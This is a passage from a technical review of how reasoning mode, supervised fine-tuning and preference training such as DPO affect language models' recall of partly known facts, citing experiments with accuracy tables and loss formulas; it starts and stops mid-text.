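Reasoning also tends to help with the same facts as a hint does. Sok and colleagues gave two models the first token of the correct answer to questions they had got wrong. This corrected about 60% of the errors that reasoning could correct within 16 attempts, but only 27–34% of the errors it could not. Some of the facts that reasoning helped with may have been easier to recall, and 16 attempts without reasoning might have found them too.

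### Extra computation

One explanation is that writing text before the answer gives the model more computation, so even meaningless text could help. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much processing it can do before it produces the first token of an answer. Each token it writes beforehand adds another pass through the layers, and attention makes the results available to later tokens.

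Gekhman and colleagues tested this by replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and having the model answer again. Compared with no reasoning, this raised single-draw accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 20.6% to 26.2%. On EntityQuestions, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 55.4%.

Some of this gain could come from reasoning mode itself, because training may have made the model better at answering when the reasoning block contains text. As a control, the researchers inserted the phrase only once. The model did consistently better with the longer filler, so the additional computation must have contributed.

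For example, one question was when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without reasoning, the model answered 2019. It gave the correct year, 2018, after its own reasoning, even though that reasoning contained no useful facts. It was also correct after filler text of the same length, but wrong again when the filler was a single "Let me think."

The benefit has a limit. On SimpleQA-Verified, results improved until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then got worse at 4,000 and beyond.

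Filler never fully matched real reasoning across the range of k, but it came close when the model gave a single answer. In a separate analysis of nearly the same questions, ordinary reasoning scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, less than two points above filler on both. So the content of the reasoning may matter most for answers the model rarely produces.

### Factual priming

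The model's reasoning on these questions rarely contains a chain of deductions. It mostly lists possible answers, plans web searches that the model cannot carry out, and recalls related facts. Gekhman and colleagues proposed that these related facts make the right answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming. They tested it as follows:

1. Use another model to extract the facts stated in the reasoning.
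2. Remove any that only repeat the question.
3. Remove any that identify the correct answer, or the answer the model eventually gave, as the answer to the question.
4. Switch reasoning off, add the remaining facts to the prompt and ask the question again.

The list of facts recovered most of the gain in pass@k and worked much better than filler of similar length. When the researchers put the list in the reasoning block instead, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as it did with its full reasoning and used far less computation.

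In one example, researchers asked Gemini-2.5-Flash to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the rest of the list with reasoning off, and it still answered correctly. When they replaced the list with filler, it named the seventh king.

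The example shows that related facts can help, but it is not a pure case of priming. A list of the first nine kings also removes the need to count, so the model only has to recall who came next.

The list could still contain the right name, because the filter kept facts that mentioned the answer in some other connection. The researchers therefore tried a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer. The gain was smaller, but the model still did considerably better with the list than with filler.

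### False facts in the reasoning

A model can recall false facts while reasoning toward an answer. Gekhman and colleagues checked the recalled facts with a model that could search the web. On SimpleQA-Verified, the answer was correct 41.4% of the time when every recalled fact was correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could explain much of this difference, since they are likely to produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared responses to the same question, using only questions with at least ten responses with a false fact and ten without. They plotted accuracy with a false fact against accuracy without one and fitted a line. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference, so a gap remained, though a smaller one.

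These slopes probably exaggerate the remaining gap, because random error also flattens a fitted line. If false facts made no difference and the questions' true accuracies were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected slope would still be about 0.83 if each question had only ten responses without a false fact, and about 0.96 if each had 50.

A simulation in the same paper better indicates the size of the effect. The researchers used the 100 existing responses to each question to calculate the expected accuracy if a system kept only some of them.

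| Responses kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only those that recall facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only those whose recalled facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Each row averages over the same questions, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gains. Removing the responses with false facts added 1.1 points on one set and 1.4 on the other. The effect within a question therefore seems real, but it is much smaller than the 15-point gap between 41.4% and 26.4%.

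The selection would also be awkward to use in practice, because it relied on a web search to check the facts, and a system with web search could look up the answer instead.

It is also uncertain whether the false facts cause the wrong answers. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, points out that the researchers observed the false facts but did not insert them. A model that would have given the wrong answer anyway may produce false facts consistent with it. Inserting a false fact into otherwise identical reasoning would be a more direct test.

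### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Several studies from 2025 seem to contradict these gains. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with their non-reasoning counterparts on six benchmarks that require long answers. Each reasoning model's share of correct claims was more than ten points lower on average. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also found more untruthful answers on three other benchmarks after reasoning training.

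The models compared in these studies differ in more than whether they reason. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 improved on SimpleQA while OpenAI's o3 hallucinated more, and finds that the result depended on how the models were trained. The survey by Yu and colleagues describes 12 pairs of models, each with one model that had reasoning training and one that did not. All four models trained on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning improved on both sets of factual questions. The three trained only with reinforcement learning got worse on TriviaQA.

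Testing the same model with reasoning on and off avoids comparing models that were trained differently. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested six models this way on SimpleQA and counted wrong answers separately from refusals to answer. The table gives percentages of all questions. For the GPT-5 models, "off" means the minimal reasoning setting.

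| Model | Correct, off | Correct, on | Wrong, off | Wrong, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 82.4 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 37.5 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 48.6 | 33.1 |

With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 70% of the questions instead of 42%, so it gave many more right answers and many more wrong ones. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 30% to 32%. GPT-5 also attempted more questions, but its accuracy on them rose from 45% to 74%. Reasoning mostly did not help the Qwen models with these obscure facts, except that it led them to decline more often.

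Making a model reason for longer helps much less than switching reasoning on. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models, and most did not become consistently more accurate with longer reasoning. When they raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high, wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. In one case, it began with a tentative date, invented supporting details and ended with a confident wrong answer. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors at higher effort, but mainly because it declined more questions.

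Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the limit. Let A be the correct answer to a question c, p̂ the fixed model, T everything it writes, and R its final answer. Since the model has no outside source, information about A can reach R only through p̂ and then T. It follows that:

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Reasoning cannot add information about a fact that the parameters don't contain. It could help a model state fact C, which the model stores but never gives when asked, but it cannot recover fact D, the name of the village's first postmaster, if the model never stored it. Reasoning could still widen the potential boundary, because models store many facts that they don't give in response to an ordinary question.

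Two papers from 2026 are broadly consistent with this account. *PhantomBench* found that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models about things that do not exist, but that a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate. GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium reasoning effort than at low. *HalluHard* found that more reasoning effort did not consistently reduce hallucination, and that models with stronger reasoning tended to write longer and more detailed answers, which leave more room for error.

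Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources for a controlled comparison in which one change improved reasoning but made factual answers less reliable, and found none. The trade-off may still occur, but much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in training, answer length and how often models decline to answer.

### Is a fact reached only through reasoning reliable?

Some facts fall inside the essential boundary only when reasoning is on. Calderon and colleagues found that 10–20% of the facts in their test were accessible to the strongest models only through reasoning. Users who turn reasoning off to save time or money can't rely on the model for these facts, so it makes sense to measure the essential boundary separately with reasoning on and off.

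Reasoning can also make a model get a question wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions with and without reasoning. Reasoning corrected wrong answers on 11.7% of the questions but made correct answers wrong on 7.5%, about one in seven of the questions the model had got right without reasoning. In one example, the model correctly said without reasoning that Australia administers Christmas Island, but when it reasoned first, it confused the island with British territories and named the United Kingdom.

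Some of these changes would have happened even between two runs in the same mode, because the researchers sampled the answers and the results for partly known facts could differ each time. A second run without reasoning would show how many of the losses were due to chance.

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that in nearly 70% of the hallucinated responses it examined, the model got a fact wrong during its reasoning but answered correctly when asked for that fact alone.

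Reasoning only when needed would use less computation and might avoid some of these losses. But the system would have to recognise when a direct answer is likely to be wrong, which is hard. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide from the question whether Qwen3-8B should reason, but it captured only about half of the accuracy gained by always reasoning. Average accuracy over six question sets was 25.7% when the model never reasoned, 26.6% with the classifier and 27.6% when it always reasoned.

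Checking whether repeated answers agree may not solve the problem either. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, typically by about 13 percentage points. If the same is true of factual recall, agreement between answers is weaker evidence of correctness with reasoning than without it.

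Calderon and colleagues suggest that better direct recall would remove the need to decide when a model should reason. Improving direct recall would require changing the model's parameters, which switching reasoning on does not.

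## Does supervised fine-tuning make partly known facts reliable?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can teach a model to answer the questions in its training set, but only some of the benefit carries over to other partly known facts. In most experiments, the gain on facts outside the training set is a few percentage points. The size of the gain depends on which facts the model trains on, how long it trains and how closely the test questions resemble the training questions.

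### What training on one answer does

SFT shows the model a question q with a correct answer a, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss:

L = −Σ log P(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer, and the loss is zero when the model gives each a probability of 1. If the right token has probability p, the loss pushes its score up in proportion to 1 − p and every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability. Suppose that for fact B, the footballer's birthplace, the right town has a probability of 9% and the larger town nearby has 60%. If each name is a single token, the upward push on the right town is 0.91 and the downward push on the larger town is 0.60. For a fact the model already gets right 95% of the time, the upward push is only 0.05.

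Enough repetitions will make the right town the most probable answer to that question. But the same parameters produce the model's other answers, so training on fact B can make those better or worse.

A higher score after SFT can therefore have several causes. The model may have learned the trained fact, which a developer can check by asking the training question again. It may have become better at stating other partly known facts, which only questions about untrained facts can show. Or it may have learned to reply with the name of a town instead of a long sentence, which raises its score under strict grading even if its recall hasn't improved. To distinguish better recall from a change in answer format, researchers can train copies of a model on questions that have the same form but cover different facts.

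### Training on known and unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues made this comparison by fine-tuning Google's PaLM 2 on 6,142 questions from 12 EntityQuestions relations and testing it on other questions from the same relations. The training sets had the same size and format, but their share of Unknown facts, which the model had never answered correctly in the SliCK test, ranged from 0% to 100%.

The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on a separate development set usually peaked after five to ten passes through the training data. By then, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes, it had learned nearly all of both.

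Test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown facts rose, and it fell further with longer training. Removing the Unknown facts from the mixed training sets made almost no difference when training stopped early, because a model trained on the full mix had not yet learned many of them. After long training, the model did better without them.

A linear model summarised the results:

Accuracy = β₀ + β_kn(N_kn / |D|) + β_unk(N_unk / |D|)

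N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of known and Unknown examples the model has learned, and |D| is the size of the training set. The estimates were 7.3 percentage points for β_kn and −8.3 for β_unk, so accuracy on other facts was higher when the model had learned more known examples and lower when it had learned more Unknown ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes such losses to interference with facts the model already stores.

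Gekhman and colleagues then trained the model on one SliCK category at a time, from HighlyKnown down to Unknown, and on a natural mix of all four. The table gives two accuracies in percent, separated by a slash. The first is with early stopping, and the second is after 50 passes through the training data.

| Training facts | All test facts | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
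| HighlyKnown | 40.5 / 40.0 | 98.7 / 98.4 | 60.1 / 58.8 | 9.0 / 8.5 | 0.6 / 0.7 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 / 43.2 | 98.4 / 97.5 | 69.9 / 68.2 | 12.1 / 12.9 | 1.0 / 1.3 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 / 35.4 | 95.0 / 73.5 | 59.2 / 55.8 | 8.6 / 17.2 | 0.4 / 2.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 / 25.8 | 95.6 / 55.8 | 52.9 / 36.6 | 6.5 / 12.2 | 0.6 / 3.2 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 / 41.8 | 98.0 / 95.5 | 67.6 / 61.7 | 14.1 / 14.8 | 1.8 / 2.5 |

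Training on MaybeKnown facts did better than training on HighlyKnown ones, almost entirely because accuracy on other MaybeKnown facts was ten points higher. Both training sets had the same form of answer, so learning that form can't alone explain the difference.

The size of the training signal may explain this. A model already gives the answers to HighlyKnown questions a high probability, so training on them changes little beyond the form of its replies. With a MaybeKnown fact, the model can reduce the loss by making better use of what it has stored. With an Unknown fact, it can only memorise the answer, which probably explains why long training on Unknown facts did so much damage. Early stopping limited the damage by ending training before the model had memorised those facts.

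The table compares training sets with one another, so it doesn't show how many MaybeKnown facts SFT improved. The original model already got each of them right with at least one set of examples. The comparison is clearer for WeaklyKnown facts, which the original model got wrong under greedy decoding with all ten sets of examples. After training on the natural mix with early stopping, the model got 14.1% of them right. It would probably have got some of these right with an eleventh set of examples and no training, so the true effect is smaller.

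Training on only MaybeKnown facts also had little practical advantage over the natural mix when training stopped early (43.6% against 43.5%). The advantage grew to 1.4 points after 50 passes.

### Which facts make the best training examples?

Later work on other models also supports training on partly known facts. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorted EntityQuestions facts about places into five levels by how often the model completed them correctly before fine-tuning, then fine-tuned it on 1,920 facts from one level at a time. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3-8B in percent. The two averages weight the levels equally, and "other topics" are 14 question types that were not in the training data.

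| Training facts (share of correct completions) | Test: 0% | Test: up to 25% | Test: 25–50% | Test: 50–75% | Test: over 75% | Average | Average, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.8 | 16.1 | 55.0 | 71.1 | 83.5 | 45.5 | 46.2 |
| Up to 25% | 1.0 | 40.1 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 84.2 | 52.7 | 50.8 |
| 25–50% | 0.8 | 36.6 | 75.6 | 84.0 | 90.7 | 57.5 | 53.7 |
| 50–75% | 0.6 | 27.2 | 70.3 | 85.9 | 91.7 | 55.2 | 51.0 |
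| Over 75% | 0.6 | 24.3 | 68.3 | 83.3 | 93.2 | 53.9 | 50.3 |

Facts that the model completed correctly 25–50% of the time were the best training examples overall, for both the same topics and other topics. They were also best for the 70-billion-parameter version.

On the topics used in training, the model answered test facts at each level best after training on facts from the same level. It may have learned how to retrieve facts of that difficulty, or which answers are common among them. The pattern was much weaker on other topics, so much of the benefit was specific to the type of question. For test facts with up to 25% correct completions, training on the same level instead of the best-known facts added 16 points on the training topics but only about 6 on others.

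More training data often made the results worse. Accuracy peaked at only 240 examples, whichever level they came from. LLaMA-3-8B scored 8.9 points lower when trained on 1,920 examples of facts it had never completed correctly than when trained on 240.

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, seem to reach a different conclusion, that well-known facts make the best training examples. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on either the more popular or the less popular half of a question set. Training on the more popular half gave better results on PopQA, EntityQuestions and history questions, and the advantage was larger for less popular test facts than for the most popular ones.

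The two conclusions are compatible because the popular half of PopQA must include many partly known facts, given that models of this size answer well under half of all the questions correctly. The other half probably consists mostly of facts the models can't state at all.

Ghosal and colleagues explain their result with a simplified transformer that has one layer. When asked for a person's occupation, the model can use what it has stored about that person, or it can ignore the name and give a common occupation such as "actor". Training changes how much attention the model pays to the name, in proportion to:

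s_rel − p_rel

Here s_rel measures how strongly the subject's name indicates the right answer, beyond what the model already predicts, and p_rel measures the same for the words that specify the relation. For a well-stored fact, s_rel minus p_rel tends to be positive, so training increases attention to the name. For a poorly stored fact it can be negative, and the model then learns to rely on the relation words instead. Either change affects every question about that relation, including questions about people not in the training set.

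They tested this by training only on questions whose answers were "USA", "soccer" or "actor", then testing on questions from the same relations that had other answers. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. Both training sets had the same format and answers, so SFT must have changed how well the model used its stored knowledge. The comparison can't show how much of the gap came from popular subjects helping and obscure ones doing harm. The untrained model scored 20.1%, but it hadn't learned the expected answer format, so its score isn't a fair baseline for recall.

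### Does SFT teach only style?

*LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment, the training that follows, mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small training set should be enough for alignment. The paper used 1,000 prompts with responses in the style of a helpful assistant.

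Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. They fine-tuned Llama-3, Llama-2 and Mistral models on training sets of increasing size. On mathematics and on questions that require several facts, formatting errors almost stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors continued to fall. They also trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples from *LIMA* and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The *LIMA* version solved only 14.7% of the test problems, compared with 46.5% for the mathematics version, yet a language model acting as judge preferred the *LIMA* version's responses 84% of the time. Judging responses by preference can therefore make a change of style look like an improvement in ability.

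Their test of new knowledge used 100 news events from after the model's training data ended. After fine-tuning on a direct question about each event, the base model answered 65% of those questions correctly. A version that had already trained on multi-step questions improved from 32% to 81% on the same questions, and from 27% to 55% on follow-up questions that combined the event with another fact. SFT can therefore add facts as well as style. However, the direct questions were also the training questions, and since that version answered some of them correctly before training on the events, it may have guessed some answers or already known some of the facts.

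Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the dispute arises partly because nobody had defined the hypothesis precisely. They measure how much information someone must add to a model θ for it to reach a score δ on a task T:

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches δ when given θ

The program that adapts a model can contain training data, changes to the parameters or a prompt. The length of the shortest possible program is impossible to compute, so the reported lengths are for the shortest programs found. For Olmo3-32B, a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to reach 72.2% on school mathematics problems, although no pretrained model in the study scored above 29.6% without adaptation. Pretrained models sometimes needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach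 their best scores, while post-trained models came close to theirs with little more than a kilobyte. Post-training had already included data for these tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) uses a narrower criterion, counting knowledge as superficial only if retraining the model's output layer can bring it out. Mathematical knowledge did not meet this criterion. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that a model may hold knowledge in forms that one linear layer cannot extract.

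None of these tests measures direct recall of partly known facts. Gekhman and colleagues' results are more relevant but support only part of the hypothesis. Their model was slow to learn new facts, which fits the idea that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining. However, MaybeKnown examples worked better than HighlyKnown ones. If SFT taught only style, 6,142 HighlyKnown examples should have been enough to teach such a simple form of answer.

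A prompt can provide much of the same benefit. In *From Parameters to Prompts* (Gong, Huang and Liang, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.3% on EntityQuestions after training on known facts and 28.3% after training on unknown ones, with early stopping. Worked examples in the prompt raised these scores to 43.5% and 41.6%, shrinking the gap from 12 points to 2. Training on unknown facts evidently made many answers harder to retrieve without erasing them. The gap also nearly disappeared on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, but choosing from a list is easier than recall, which could hide a difference.

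### Matching training answers to what the model knows

The training data for an assistant usually consists of long responses, and one response can mix facts that the model knows with others that it doesn't. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tried to remove the unknown ones before training. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, works as follows:

1. Another language model splits each training response into separate claims and picks out those that require stored knowledge.
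2. It writes five questions about each of these claims.
3. The base model answers every question twice, at a temperature of 0.5.
4. A claim counts as known if at least two questions receive an answer that supports it and no more than two receive an answer that contradicts it.
5. The other model rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

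This rule admits many partly known facts, because a claim can pass even if the base model contradicts it on two of the five questions. A fact like B would usually fail, because the model names the wrong town on most attempts.

The researchers applied the method to 3,468 conversations from Open Assistant, a public collection written by volunteers, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the result. About 79% of the claims that required stored knowledge passed. The researchers compared Recall Rewrite with ordinary SFT and three other methods. FLAME trains the model on its own responses to factual prompts. UNIT_cut removes claims to which the model assigns low probability. Evidence Rewrite, their other new method, starts from the model's own responses and keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports.

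Each model wrote on 500 varied subjects in a test called WildHalu and on 500 people in a biography test. An automatic checker compared every claim with web pages or Wikipedia. The share of supported claims in the table excludes refusals.

| Method | WildHalu: supported | Supported claims | Refusals | Biographies: supported | Supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
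| FLAME | 73.0% | 7,882 | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT_cut | 81.2% | 8,111 | 0 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 7,842 | 1 | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite made the model's claims more accurate, but it also cut the number of supported biography claims by about half compared with ordinary SFT. Judging by the figures, unsupported claims fell much further, from about 9,000 to 2,000. Accuracy therefore improved mainly because the model left out more claims. UNIT_cut removed some false claims but left the number of correct ones almost the same as with ordinary SFT.

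Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims in the training data while keeping the prompts and the numbers of responses and refusals the same, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. When all, half or none of the claims that required stored knowledge were known, the share of supported claims in biographies was 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1% respectively, and the trained models refused 214, 13 and 4 times. Accuracy barely differed between half and none, so the benefit appeared only when the researchers removed every unknown claim. One possible reason is that the training data shows clearly when to refuse only if the other responses contain no unknown claims. The responses with no known claims were also shorter, which the experiment didn't control for.

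The method had a similar effect on OLMo 3 7B, where the supported share rose from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu and from 37.3% to 47.3% in biographies. With the method, Qwen3-4B also refused 66% of questions about invented concepts, up from 44%, but a larger share of its refusals were mistaken. Average performance on coding, mathematics and other general tests fell by less than one point.

### Do the gains reach facts outside the training set?

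Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes some partly known facts reliable, but the results differ between question sets. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as a baseline for reinforcement learning, and removed every test question about a fact that was also in the training data. The table gives the change in accuracy after SFT, in percentage points.

| Question set | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
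|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | +6.0 | +4.7 | +5.1 |
| TriviaQA | −1.2 | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| Natural Questions | −0.7 | +2.6 | +2.3 |
| SimpleQA | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.2 |

A better answer format probably explains little of the gain on PopQA, because these models had already learned to follow instructions and the grader accepted different wordings of the same answer. A more likely reason is that PopQA's questions follow a few fixed templates, so a model can practise retrieving the same relation many times. It can also learn which answers are common, such as "actor" for an occupation, so some of the gain may come from better guesses. TriviaQA and Natural Questions are much more varied, and the models rarely had the right answer to a SimpleQA question in the first place.

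Gekhman and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested PaLM 2 on seven relations that were not in the training data. The estimated benefit of learning known examples fell from 7.3 points to 3.2, so less than half of it carried over to these new types of question.

Even these gains don't show that a fact has crossed the essential boundary, because the tests on short questions checked only one greedy answer to one wording of each question. A fact like B could pass such a test if SFT raised the right town's probability just above the larger town's, but the model would still name the wrong town in many samples or when someone phrased the question differently.

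## Does preference training make partly known facts reliable?

There is little evidence that preference training makes partly known facts reliable. Training on factual preference pairs often makes a model's long answers more accurate, but much of the improvement comes from leaving out claims that are likely to be wrong. On short questions, where the model must give one answer or decline, the gains are small or absent.

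### The DPO loss, applied to one fact

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the usual method, DPO. Each training example has a question x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. Training reduces this loss:

L = −log σ(β log [π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x)])

- π is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before training. The first ratio therefore measures how much more probable the preferred answer has become.
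- The second ratio measures the same for the rejected answer.
- β scales the difference between the two logarithms. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is small when that number is close to 1.

Suppose that for fact B, the footballer's birthplace, the model initially gives the right town a probability of 9% and the larger town nearby 40%. The right town is the preferred answer and the larger town is the rejected one. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and the larger town falls to 20% while the right town stays at 9%, the loss drops to about 0.659, even though the model is no more likely to give the right answer.

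The loss can fall even when the right answer becomes less likely. If the right town drops to 6% and the larger town to 10%, the loss falls to about 0.645. The two towns become equally likely when the loss reaches about 0.621, but the formula doesn't treat that point specially, and training continues past it in the same way.

### Where the freed probability goes

Halving the larger town's probability frees 20 percentage points. If the other answers share them in proportion to their existing probabilities, the right town rises only from 9% to 12%. A third town that started at 18% would rise to 24%, and greedy decoding would return it instead.

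Each training step pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. If training could adjust each score separately, the preferred answer would always gain, but the answers share parameters, so the two pushes can interfere. The preferred answer can then become less probable even as the loss falls, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

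They trained models on single prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other forms of the same word, such as "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely. Their analysis predicts that the preferred answer loses more probability when the model represents the preferred and rejected answers similarly. The names of two neighbouring towns could well be such a pair in a factual question, though these prompts asked for opinions instead of facts.

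Displacement also affects questions outside the training set. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred and rejected responses both lost probability on test data. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that the lost probability can shift to answers that were already likely, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds this effect stronger when the rejected answer is already improbable. The choice of rejected answer therefore matters for fact B. Lowering the probability of a village that the model names once in a thousand samples could raise the probability of the larger town, the main wrong answer.

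### How researchers make factual preference pairs

For a short question, a developer can sample several answers and pair a right one with a wrong one. Ten samples would include the right town for fact B about 61% of the time. If the model never states a fact, the developer has to supply the right answer to make a pair.

Long answers mix true and false claims, so researchers rank whole responses. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, did this as follows:

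1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the model.
2. Have GPT-3.5 split each response into separate claims.
3. Score each claim, either by checking it against Wikipedia or by measuring the model's confidence.
4. Average the scores, and in every pair of responses to the same prompt, prefer the one with the higher average.

To measure confidence, they turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the share of answers that matched the most common one. This score depends on the question, not on which answer the response gave, so a biography that gives the footballer's correct birthplace and one that gives a wrong one would both score about 0.40 on that claim. Pairs scored this way can teach the model to avoid mentioning birthplaces it is unsure of, but not which town is right.

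Tian and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on biographies of 296 people and tested them on 59 others. With supervised fine-tuning alone, 70% of Llama-2's claims were correct. Preference training raised this to 90% when the preference pairs were ranked using Wikipedia, and to 85% when they were ranked by the model's confidence. The same automatic checker ranked the Wikipedia-based pairs and graded the results, but human raters also found a gain for the older Llama-1, from 58% to 85%.

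The source of the preferred text matters as well as its accuracy. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first trained Llama-2-7B to prefer biographies it had written using retrieved documents over ones it had written without them. The preferred biographies were more accurate, yet this training raised wrong claims per biography from 23.7 to 34.9 and slightly lowered the number of correct ones. When the model wrote both responses in each pair without documents, wrong claims fell from 21.8 to 20.7 and correct ones rose from 13.4 to 15.4. One explanation is that the document-based pairs taught the model to write as if it had a source, even about facts it had never stored.

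### Labelling each sentence

Ranking whole responses has a side effect. DPO raises the probability of false sentences in the preferred response and lowers that of true sentences in the rejected one. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, removed these sentences from the loss:

L = −log σ(β M₊ − β M₋)

M₊ is the sum of log [π(s) / π_ref(s)] over only the correct sentences s in the preferred response, where π(s) is the probability of s given the prompt and the text before it. M₋ is the same sum over only the incorrect sentences in the rejected response.

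One experiment sampled 32 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of about 8,000 questions. An annotator model, ANAH-v2, checked every sentence against a reference document. For each question, the responses with the highest and lowest shares of acceptable sentences formed a preference pair. The test set had 177 questions on topics absent from training.

By ANAH-v2's count, the share of acceptable sentences rose from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for DPO without the mask. FactScore, a separate checker that counts individual claims, measured a much smaller improvement on the same questions, from 19.4% to 25.6%. Part of the difference may arise because ANAH-v2 counts sentences with no factual content as acceptable, so adding them can only raise the score. One of the paper's sample answers after training ends with such a sentence, which hopes that the explanation helps.

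The benefit spread to related topics. Training on the half of the topics closest to the test topics in Llama's representations gave a score of 73.4%, compared with 68.9% for the more distant half. With the same number of questions, covering more topics worked better (69.0%) than asking several questions about fewer topics (65.0%).

### More accurate by saying less

Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 claims, 12 of them right. If it drops 10 doubtful claims, 4 of which were right, then 8 right claims and 2 wrong ones remain. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, although the model has not learned to state any fact more reliably.

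Counting correct claims as well as errors helps show this. The table gives the average number of claims per biography before and after training on factual pairs. For Tian and colleagues, the "before" model had already undergone supervised fine-tuning.

| Study and model | Pairs | Correct, before | Correct, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | checked against Wikipedia | 12.2 | 17.1 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
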